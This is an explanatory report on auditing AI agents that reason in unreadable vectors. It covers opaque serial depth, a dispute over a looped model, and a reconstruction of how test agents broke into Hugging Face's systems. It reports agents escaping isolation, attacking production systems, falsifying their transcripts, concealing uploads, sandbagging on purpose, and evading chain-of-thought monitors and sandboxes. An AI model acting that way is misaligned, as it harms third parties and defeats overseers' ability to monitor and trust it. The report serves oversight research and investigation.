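# Auditing AI agents whose intermediate reasoning leaves no readable record

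## How a model can reason without writing anything down

An AI agent is a model that uses tools (commands, web requests, payments) over many steps to carry out a task. Most agents run on language models that write out their reasoning in ordinary words before each answer or action. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and people investigating why an agent did something harmful usually start there. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes reading the chain of thought as potentially far more effective than watching a model's actions and outputs alone. Some models, however, do part or all of their intermediate reasoning in vectors, which are long lists of numbers that never become text. This is called latent reasoning, and an ordinary log of what the agent read and wrote does not record it.

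An audit is a systematic examination of a model or agent by people with enough access to establish how it behaves and what causes that behaviour. An incident investigation starts from one harmful event and works back to what the agent did and why. Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation must answer for the event and bear the consequences. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* places auditing before deployment, investigation after an incident, and monitoring in between. Audits and investigations share many methods, since a technique for reading a model's internals works the same way before an incident as after it.

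### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each input token, called the token's embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. At each position in the text, a layer mixes in information from earlier positions (called attention) and then transforms the result. The vector a layer outputs at one position is called an activation. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model with activations of 5,280 numbers each and a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens.

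The model computes probabilities for the next token from the last hidden state, h_t, which is the activation at the top of the stack at position t. It multiplies h_t by a matrix W to get a score for each possible token, then converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, written softmax(W h_t). The software running the model picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again with that token's embedding as the latest input.

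Very little gets through that step. One token out of 65,536 carries at most 16 bits, while 5,280 numbers at 16 bits apiece take up 84,480. Later positions can still use what earlier positions computed, but only in one direction: information moves forward through the text and up through the layers. As Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out, a result that emerges near the top has no way back to the bottom except as a token. Roughly speaking, then, a computation with more consecutive steps than the stack has layers must go through the text at some point. (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, give the name opaque serial depth to the length of the longest computation that avoids readable intermediate steps.)

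The chain of thought is a record more or less by accident. The model needs it as working memory, and because it learned to write from human text, it mostly uses words the way people do. Korbak and colleagues claim only that some of the reasoning on a hard task has to appear in the text, so the incriminating part could still be missing. They also leave open whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning, and an agent needs hardly any reasoning to delete the wrong database.

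### Feeding the vector back

The most direct way to do without the text is to skip the choice of a token. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, did this with a method they named Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". A marker after the question switches the model into latent mode. From then on the last hidden state goes straight back in as the next input, in the place where a word's embedding would normally sit, until a closing marker returns the model to words. Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, write the loop in a form that also covers CODI, a later method of the same family:

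h_t = F(x, e_1…e_t)

e_{t+1} = g(h_t)

Here x is the question, F is the whole stack of layers, and h_t is the last hidden state after t latent steps. The vector e_{t+1} is the model's next input, called a continuous thought. When a model writes normally, g picks a token and looks up its embedding. In Coconut, g returns the vector unchanged. *CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) makes g a small trained network of two layers followed by a normalisation step. Both groups fixed the number of latent steps at six in their arithmetic experiments, so the number of steps doesn't indicate how hard the model found a problem, whereas a written chain of thought gets longer when the model struggles.

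Both methods depend on written reasoning during training. Hao and colleagues begin with worked solutions and remove them one step at a time. In arithmetic, they replace each deleted step with two continuous thoughts. They score the model only on the text that remains. This rewards continuous thoughts for helping to predict that text, whether or not they mean the same as the steps they replaced. Shen and colleagues train a single model on two tasks at once, first with the solution written out and second with continuous thoughts. Training pulls the model's activations in the second task towards those in the first at the token just before the answer.

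In Hao and colleagues' tests on GSM8k, a set of grade-school word problems, GPT-2 (a small model from 2019) got 42.9% right with written steps, 34.1% with Coconut, and 16.5% when it had to answer immediately. CODI nearly matched written steps on the same model, at 43.7% against 44.1%, and ran about 2.7 times faster. With a larger Llama model of one billion parameters, it fell further behind, at 55.6% against 61.6%. The latent vectors clearly contribute to arithmetic, since Aswal and colleagues' copy of Coconut dropped from 35.7% to 7.7% when they removed the vectors at run time. On a logic task the same removal made almost no difference, so the presence of latent vectors does not prove that the model used them.

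### Running the same layers again

A looped model still produces tokens but does more computation between them. It passes its activations through the same layers several times before producing each token, a design also called recurrent depth. An ordinary model applies its stack of layers, M, once per token, while a looped model computes M(M(M(…))), with one M per pass. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ouro, a family of models that make four passes. Sebastian Raschka, who writes explainers on language-model architecture, calculates that the larger Ouro reasoning model runs 48 layers four times, or 192 layer applications per token. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes a model with 22 layers and two passes. Its developers found that further passes brought only marginal gains and made training slower and less stable.

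Geiping and colleagues loop only the middle layers of their model. Two opening layers turn the text into vectors e. A block R of four layers then repeatedly updates a state, s_i = R(e, s_{i−1}), starting from random noise. Two closing layers turn the final state into probabilities for the next token. The model has eight layers, but with 32 loops it behaves like one with 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132. Whoever runs it can change the number of loops each time.

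*LoopMTP* (2026) classes looping and vector feedback as latent reasoning along two different axes, which is fair as a matter of architecture, but the two are quite different for someone reading the logs. Coconut's vector feedback removes the words, while a looped model can still write a full chain of thought, as Raschka stresses, with more computation behind each word. Looped models are also much further along in development. According to *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026), several research groups have released them at between 1 and 3.5 billion parameters. Fortune (2026) covered a report that OpenAI's Astra uses the technique, and OpenAI's researchers accused the publication that first ran the report of causing undue alarm.

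### One sum, worked both ways

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) give a simple example in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes to finish a sudoku. How long does she spend solving 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus? The written solution has three steps: 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. A Coconut version of GPT-2 also answered 70. The table shows what an ordinary text log would contain in each case.

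| Way of working | Between question and answer | On disk afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | Three equations, token by token | The question, all three equations, the answer 70 |
| Coconut or CODI | Six vectors, each one the next input | The question, an opening and a closing marker, the answer 70 |
| Looped model that answers at once | Several passes through the same layers | The question, the answer 70 |
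| Looped model that writes its steps | Several passes before every token of the equations | The question, all three equations, the answer 70, and nothing from the passes |

Suppose the model had answered 90. With the written equations, anyone can check whether it miscounted the sudokus or added wrong. The Coconut log contains only the question and the wrong answer. The six vectors were in the memory of the chip that ran the model, and were lost when the server reused that memory. Dilgren and Wiegreffe were able to read 30, 40 and 70 from the vectors, but they ran the model themselves and had access to them.

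The latent version may not have gone through three steps in that order. The two multiplications are independent, so a model could do them at the same time. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) proves a general version of this. Written reasoning can solve such a problem in a number of steps proportional to the number of operations, which for Carmen is three. Latent reasoning can solve it in a number of steps proportional to the longest chain of dependent operations, here two, because one vector can hold several results at once. The proof concerns what a large enough model could do, and trained models may well work less efficiently. Still, an investigator who expects one vector per step could be looking for a sequence that never happened.

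### Never written, withheld, or no use to a reader

Complaints that a model "hides its reasoning" run together several situations that call for different remedies.

Sometimes the reasoning text exists but outsiders cannot see it. Raschka notes that OpenAI has kept most of its models' raw reasoning from users since o1, its first reasoning model. The company can still read that text for as long as it keeps it. An outside investigator needs access to the text and a rule against deleting it too early. Both are legal and administrative problems that can be solved without examining the model's internals.

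In other cases the model reasons in text that a person can't understand. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) trained models at IBM to reason in a reserved vocabulary of made-up tokens. In one example, a car drives from A to B at 60 km/h, rests for half an hour and returns at 80 km/h, taking four hours in all. In an ordinary chain of thought, the model sets up an equation and finds the distance, 120 km, in eight steps. In the abstract version, it reaches the same answer through a string that begins C, AE, F, A, BB. An investigator has more to work with here than with Coconut, because every token is saved on disk and can be copied, counted or compared with other runs.

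Readable text can also mislead. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) cites experiments in which a hint in the prompt changed a model's answer but the written reasoning never mentioned the hint. Zhu and colleagues use this problem to argue for looping. They report that Ouro's successive internal states agree better with its final outputs than a written chain of thought does, and they take this as a sign of greater faithfulness. They may be right, but those states are vectors, so a person with only the log still has nothing to read. An investigator can at least check an unfaithful text against what the agent did.

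When a model reasons without writing anything down, a disclosure order cannot produce the reasoning, because no document contains it. The log does not contain the model's activations either, so they are available only if someone saved them or can run the model again to recompute them. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) make the same point about monitoring in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, since monitors must then work from activations or from attempts to turn them back into words. They tested how well monitors could tell that a model had relied on a hint in mathematics and question answering. The nature of the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals mattered more than whether the model had reasoned in words or in vectors. This is somewhat encouraging for developers, who have such access, but less so for everyone else.

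Ordinary models also do some reasoning between one token and the next, and the amount has grown. In January 2023 Leo Gao guessed that future language models would still struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought, and proposed testing this by asking a model to add uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got it right 128 times out of 128 with no written steps. The answer is 168, and neither the 92 nor the 76 that add up to it appears in the output. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* extends this kind of test to 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks with written reasoning blocked. The results give a lower bound on how much reasoning an ordinary model can do without showing it in its text.

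## Measuring how much reasoning goes unwritten

An auditor can look for unwritten reasoning in a model's design or in its behaviour. The design limits how long a computation can run before it has to pass through something readable, and anyone who knows the design can calculate that limit. Behavioural tests remove the chain of thought, or compare it with what the model did, to measure how much reasoning the model does without writing it down. In September 2026, the two approaches gave rather different impressions of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

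### Counting the steps between readable points

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a measure of depth from complexity theory rather than counting layers, because nobody has settled what counts as one layer. They break the model's computation into elementary operations called gates. A gate combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one. The gates form a circuit, and its depth is the number of gates along the longest path from input to output. Gates that don't depend on each other can run at the same time, so they don't add to each other's depth. For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of only three, because the numbers can be added in pairs, then the four sums in pairs, then the last two sums. For n numbers the depth is log₂ n, rounded up.

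A tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output has a depth of at most 9. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a function, which takes 2 steps. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights, adds the products in two rounds and applies a function, which takes 4 more. The output needs one round of multiplication and two of addition, which adds the last 3.

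Many circuits can compute the same function f, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues take the shallowest one:

Depth(f) = min over circuits C computing f of (length of the longest path in C)

Opaque serial depth is the depth of the deepest computation between points that a person can read. In an ordinary language model, those points are the tokens. The definition allows only circuits whose size is polynomial in the number of the model's parameters, because otherwise a giant table of answers to every possible input would make any model look shallow. A model that writes ten thousand tokens of reasoning has an opaque serial depth of only one pass through its layers, because the count restarts at every token.

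Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, so researchers construct one circuit and use its depth as an upper bound. For Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds by hand, from 4,490 for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest. They also wrote a program that calculates a bound from a model's code in seconds, but its results are about 28% too high.

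All of this depends on which points count as readable. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, propose a rule that a developer can apply before training starts. Under this rule, a point is readable if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text or code, and its developers have not since added new kinds of output or modified the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data. Coconut's vectors fail this test, and so do the made-up tokens that Ramji and colleagues trained a model to reason in, even though those tokens are saved on disk.

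For a standard model, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers an activation contains, S is the length of the text in tokens, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Doubling the length of the text adds one step per layer, while doubling the number of layers doubles the result. Their gates are somewhat more powerful than DeepMind's, so the two groups' figures aren't directly comparable.

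Suppose a model has 48 layers, activations of 4,096 numbers and a context window of 131,072 tokens. The sum in brackets is 4 × 12 + 17 + 17 = 82. Sheffield and colleagues multiply the depth of one pass by the number of latent steps for continuous thoughts, and by the number of loops for a looped model.

| Way of working | Calculation | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, with or without a long chain of thought | 48 × 82 | 3,936 |
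| The same layers looped four times per token | 4 × 3,936 | 15,744 |
| Six continuous thoughts | 6 × 3,936 | 23,616 |
| A thousand continuous thoughts | 1,000 × 3,936 | 3,936,000 |

According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. The looped model in the table would fall within that range. Six continuous thoughts would put it slightly above 17,000, and a thousand would put it at more than 200 times that figure. An auditor therefore learns little from looping alone. A 60-layer model that runs its stack twice is about as deep as an ordinary 120-layer model.

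The result depends heavily on the number of loops. For Geiping and colleagues' model and a text of 4,096 tokens, the formula gives about 650 with one loop and 10,700 with 32, even though the weights are the same. Sheffield and colleagues therefore recommend tracking the greatest depth a developer uses in practice.

### The dispute over Astra

On 1 September 2026 The Information reported, citing an unnamed person with knowledge of the model's development, that OpenAI's Astra used recurrent depth, meaning that it looped some of its layers. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that this might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Within hours Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", its 2023 model. He did not deny the looping,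 as Hashim (2026) points out in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, and OpenAI answered a request for details by referring back to his post.

If Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, as Pachocki's figure indicates, it still has to write down long chains of reasoning, which rules out the worst fear. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, first called the news "very bad if true", then called the clarification great news, according to *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay that collects the reactions.

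However, GPT-4 is an odd baseline because it is several generations old and its depth is not public, so outsiders can't convert the ratio into an absolute depth. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models just before Astra were plausibly about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. Open-weight models have barely become deeper in recent years, and the researchers estimate that even a doubling through looping would equal years of ordinary growth in depth.

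Other critics cared more about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might, as Fortune reported, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research worried that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence massively. In 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues, with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had described readable reasoning as a fragile opportunity and asked developers to study how to preserve it. Korbak, who had since joined OpenAI, wrote that the day a leading lab trains a recurrent model at full scale would be one of the darkest in the current AI era, but that "this day is not today". He and the critics seem to agree on the danger, but they disagree on whether a small amount of looping is already too much.

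OpenAI's own account, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, reports a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it works as intended. The card's sections on training and monitorability give no depth figure and don't describe the loops. In them, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that changes in architecture don't explain Astra's greater control over what it writes. It adds that this control has risen together with the ability to solve problems without writing anything, but leaves open whether looping contributed to that ability. Korbak went further in a post, attributing the whole drop in monitorability to a jump in intelligence.

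*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that capability can't be the full explanation, because the drop is much larger than past trends would suggest. OpenAI had also found in March that reinforcement learning (training by reward) reduced a model's control over its chain of thought, whereas Astra's control grew during that training. These are reasons to look for a second cause, but it need not be looping, since a change in the training data or indirect pressure on the text could have had the same effect. In November, Sheffield and colleagues still called the cause unclear, though they judged the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

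### Taking the written steps away

The most direct behavioural test is to make a model answer at once and find the hardest problems it can still solve. AISI does this with competition mathematics, measuring a problem's difficulty by the time a strong student would need to solve it. A model's score is the difficulty at which it gets half the problems right. In the results OpenAI published in the system card, Astra scored 30.9 minutes and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 3.6 minutes. AISI warned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its score.

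In December AISI published a broader report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that many of the properties behind monitorability are weakening, some faster than expected. 凤凰网, a Chinese news site, gives the main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) as about 40 minutes of student time for Astra and at most about 6 for the models AISI had tested before. The estimates differ between the two reports, but in both Astra is roughly seven to nine times ahead. Its depth, measured in circuit steps, probably rose two- or threefold at most. The two ratios needn't match, since they compare different units, but nobody would have expected such a jump from the depth figure alone.

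Part of the explanation may be pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Pachocki as writing that better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they reason without words. If he is right, unwritten reasoning can keep growing even if developers never change the architecture.

Investigators face a harder problem when a model writes a chain of thought that has little to do with the work. OpenAI gave models more than 13,000 tasks that paired a problem with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words. On question-answering tasks, where the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. In one example, Astra had to identify the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" and was told to think about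 anything else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near the window, then answered correctly. AISI also found that recent models were better at leaving out specified content, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Both groups gave the models explicit instructions, and AISI has no figures on how often a model does this unprompted.

### Comparing the text with what the model did

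OpenAI's other tests use a second model as a monitor, which answers questions about what the first one did. OpenAI gives the monitor the chain of thought, the actions and outputs, or everything. It scores the monitor by multiplying the share of cases it correctly flags by the share it correctly clears, so a monitor that flags everything gets zero. Monitors given only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of text. Much of the gap came from short or empty chains of thought, and it narrowed when Astra wrote more.

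Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but not always for reassuring reasons. In one test, both models smuggled the same confidential figures out in a document. Sol used acrostics and image captions, while Astra used conspicuous encoded comments. Astra scored as more transparent because it hid the figures less well.

In another experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy server. When OpenAI mentioned that a monitor was reading the chain of thought, Astra wrote much less, and some successful attacks came with no reasoning text at all. A monitor that could see the actions caught every one. Actions are far less informative when a model sandbags, meaning it does badly on purpose. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading the chain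 of thought caught fewer than 11% of Astra's sandbagged answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

Long calculations are still hard to hide. OpenAI hid mathematics problems that Astra needs between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve inside coding tasks. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor with full access noticed every time. OpenAI infers that evasion may be largely confined to misbehaviour that needs no chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that someone plotting a revolution can safely keep a notebook that the secret police will read, as long as it contains only train times and the price of eggs. This is a good objection, because an agent could write down the harmless parts of a plan and leave out its purpose. The mathematics test wouldn't detect this, since the monitor was looking for the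 calculation itself.

AISI tested how well a monitor can detect escapes when it sees only a model's actions and no reasoning text, as it would with an agent that reasons in vectors. It told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what an agent can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, according to 凤凰网, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of all runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI used a pre-release version of the model with safeguards switched off.

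Training could also remove evidence from the text while the behaviour continues. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its chain of thought mentions taking a shortcut. The model may learn to stop taking shortcuts, or only to stop mentioning them, and an auditor who counted only admissions would record an improvement either way. Redwood Research advises companies to be cautious about training on the chain of thought, and to consider not doing it. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that Anthropic trained on the chain of thought by accident.

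### What a depth figure or a test can miss

Opaque serial depth is an upper bound on what a model could compute unseen. It is a property of the model's design, so a penalty on what the model writes would not change it, even if training made the chain of thought misleading or garbled. Redwood Research accepts this limitation in exchange for a measure that developers can calculate before they spend money on training. The bound can also be far higher than the amount of unseen reasoning a model actually does. Coconut's six vectors multiply its depth by six, yet when Aswal and colleagues removed the vectors on one logic task, the results hardly changed.

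The measure also produces some false alarms. Sheffield and colleagues think the high figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, reflects a flaw in their definition, because it comes from long chains of very small computations. Depth also misses some hidden communication. Agents that share parts of their internal state can exchange a lot of unreadable information with only a small increase in depth.

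Behavioural tests can detect changes that measuring depth misses, but only if the model does its best. A model may not try hard when it has to answer at once. Training it on similar problems first would help, but might also give it an ability it didn't have. A model that can sandbag on tests of dangerous knowledge can presumably also sandbag on a test of unwritten reasoning. When OpenAI asked Astra to be less monitorable, Astra's chain of thought revealed less about its cheating on coding tasks. Independent researchers also can't easily repeat the test, because OpenAI has no plans to offer the setting that switches Astra's reasoning off.

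### Redwood's proposal for disclosure

Nine days after the Astra story broke, Redwood Research published its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026). It asks AI companies to report regularly how deep their models are and to have outsiders verify the reports. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including unreleased research prototypes. Redwood argues that a company can abandon a worrying design more easily at an early stage. Ideally, companies would give each model's depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, calculated the same way, which would avoid the problem with Pachocki's comparison to GPT-4. They would also disclose whether their agents communicate or store memories in vectors.

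The outside verifier would not have to see the architecture. Redwood thinks it could be enough to interview employees and give them a way to report false statements. This makes the scheme easier for companies to accept, but it limits the check to what employees know and are willing to tell.

Depth reports, accompanied by behavioural evidence, would be due perhaps every six months and whenever a new method makes a model significantly deeper. Companies would test whether a model can pursue a hidden side task without revealing it in its chain of thought. They would first simply instruct the model to do this, then fine-tune it to do so, partly to guard against sandbagging. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish their findings with trade secrets redacted. Each company would also publish a policy stating which designs it considers risky, what evidence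 would resolve those concerns, and how it weighs performance against monitorability.

Redwood's proposal is voluntary. Dean W. Ball, who writes on AI policy, wants legislation to establish independent audits. He compared the dispute over Astra to arguing about a company's finances on social media without audited accounts. Pachocki himself has called for mandatory safety standards that outside auditors or public bodies could enforce. Under Redwood's scheme, OpenAI would have had to publish a depth that others could compare with known models, and an outsider would have vouched for that figure. Explaining why Astra writes down less than Sol would still have required experiments on the model.

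## What written reasoning gave investigators of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents reasoned in words, and OpenAI let outsiders read that reasoning. On 26 August, OpenAI released a technical report, and METR released *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research on the investigation. They relied heavily on the agents' chain of thought, so the case is useful for asking what evidence would have remained if the agents had reasoned in vectors.

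The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation. Each had to attack a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from each other and the internet. From 8 July, agents stuck on impossible tasks left one another messages in an internal software repository, and some reached the internet. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack that reached parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed it on 21 July.

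### The evidence

Greenblatt and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw chain of thought, often over millions of tokens. They also had a copy of the message board, whose 1.2 million entries came to more than 70,000 messages and files. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

The transcripts and the board were far more useful together. Many messages were strings of abbreviations that made little sense alone, but METR could usually trace a message to the agent that wrote it and read what that agent had been working on. METR also used tracing to check how complete the transcripts were. Its tools found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages, and it concluded that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. On its first two visits, it had worked with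 about 285 transcripts, which contained only about 30% of that activity.

The reasoning text changed the explanation of the attack. METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer, which they expected to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They had already worked out how to produce the flag for any task within hours of setting up the board. OpenAI wasn't using any such check, so they could have submitted their flags and passed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, published in July, gave the goal as stealing test solutions, which is also what the actions look like, since the agents broke into a site that hosts evaluation data and downloaded private datasets.

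OpenAI still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Part of the disagreement may come from the agents' reasoning itself, which left room for argument about their motives even with the full chain of thought available. METR had AI tools label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The tools found interest in the scorer in 97 agents and interest in solutions or other agents' attempts in 89. They labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30%. METR had no time to check these labels carefully, and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

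### The gaps

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR estimated these by interpolating between moments when an agent had happened to see the time, for instance by checking the date on its computer. It tested the method on about 139,000 known times. The median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

Most transcripts also lacked small stretches of activity, partly because the agents' containers sometimes reset and erased recent history. Some transcripts probably ended early. The copy of the board didn't include the small share of messages that agents had sent through other channels. By the time OpenAI made that copy on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the board, so METR couldn't rule out that they had altered it.

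About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, which showed results that the agent's commands had not produced. The ones METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but it could have missed subtler ones. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR received.

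The agents falsified the record of their actions but apparently not their reasoning. METR searched for agents manipulating their chain of thought to fool the scorer and found none. One agent wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" The written reasoning helped the investigators because some agents falsified an entry in the record and then wrote in their reasoning that the test had worked.

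OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model, so nobody could question it or run it again. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers had no access either. Henry (2026) points out in the blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the words "activation" and "interpretability" do not appear in METR's account, and reports the same of OpenAI's. As far as the published record shows, nobody examined the model's internals during the incident or afterwards.

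Three people couldn't read 1,300 transcripts of that length in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. These AI analysts produced more than a thousand pages and made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. When one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, the AI analyst's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Sol had taken part in the incident, and METR could not rule out that it had lied in its analysis.

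### The seven questions without the reasoning text

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions for the investigation. If the same agents had taken the same actions and sent the same messages, but had reasoned in vectors that nobody saved, the transcripts would contain only the instructions, commands, results and messages. Neither organisation considered this case, so the judgements that follow are this report's inferences from METR's published methods.

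Without written reasoning, it would be just as easy to establish which models took part and whether OpenAI intended them for release. OpenAI knows which model it used in each run, and it could find the relevant runs by searching for the board's address, which agents had to use in their commands.

Even if the agents' reasoning had been unreadable, the log would still contain the prompts and instructions they received. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI left the exact prompt out of its public report, but that was OpenAI's choice and unrelated to how the model reasoned. Requests from other agents would also remain on the board, but it would be harder to know whether an agent took such a request as an order. One agent, under pressure to wreck its own task for an experiment, wrote in its reasoning, "We should obey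 collective."

Without the written reasoning, investigators could still have reconstructed most of the sequence of key actions. Commands and messages show which agent found Hugging Face credentials, when it shared them and how quickly others joined in. Hugging Face's forensic analysis, which according to The Decoder covers roughly 17,600 automated actions, provides an outside check. But investigators would have had more trouble interpreting the messages and catching falsified entries, although setting up the falsification left traces among the recorded actions that they could have looked for.

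Without the written reasoning, investigators would lose most of what they learned about the agents' reasoning and how it changed. They could still learn some motives from the board, where agents argued with each other. When one considered emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, it asked the others for consent, and another vetoed the idea as social engineering. But METR relied on the chain of thought to show that agents often knew the attack was out of bounds. One acknowledged this and went on: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

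Without the written reasoning, investigators would have no record of agents' decisions not to act. METR found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of these agents did so. Judged by their actions alone, they look the same as agents that never considered it. Another agent recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part, but without its reasoning, the log would show only that it had done something else.

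Without the written reasoning, an investigator could still conclude that the agents took active steps to conceal what they did, because they assigned one another work on falsifying records, discussed it on the board and gave malicious uploads bland labels. It would be hard, though, to establish whom they wanted to deceive. METR found frequent reasoning about getting past automated checks but only rare and weak reasoning about deceiving people, and OpenAI came to a similar view. The rarity of reasoning about deceiving people is reassuring only because investigators had the reasoning to search.

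Of the harder questions, whether and how the agents collaborated would be the easiest to answer without readable reasoning, because agents had to put their plans into words that others could read. The board contains assignments, vetoes and, later, messages cryptographically signed to prevent impersonation. METR estimates that one coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Investigators would not know why agents helped others at their own expense. One agent agreed to end its run early, with a very large budget unspent, so that the others could learn about the scorer, and its reasoning included the words "Sacrifice rational." If agents exchanged vectors instead of text, the record of collaboration would also be lost.

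At OpenAI's request, METR added the question of whether the nature of ExploitGym contributed to the incident. Much of the answer comes from counts that don't require a chain of thought. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work. The mistaken belief about the scorer also appears in messages, as abbreviations like "STRICT_CAUSAL", though an investigator might have taken a long time to work out what that meant.

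### Earlier alarms and the search through training

OpenAI says its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, if it had been running in July. Instead, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity eight days after the breach began. Henry concludes that monitoring did not fail, because it wasn't running.

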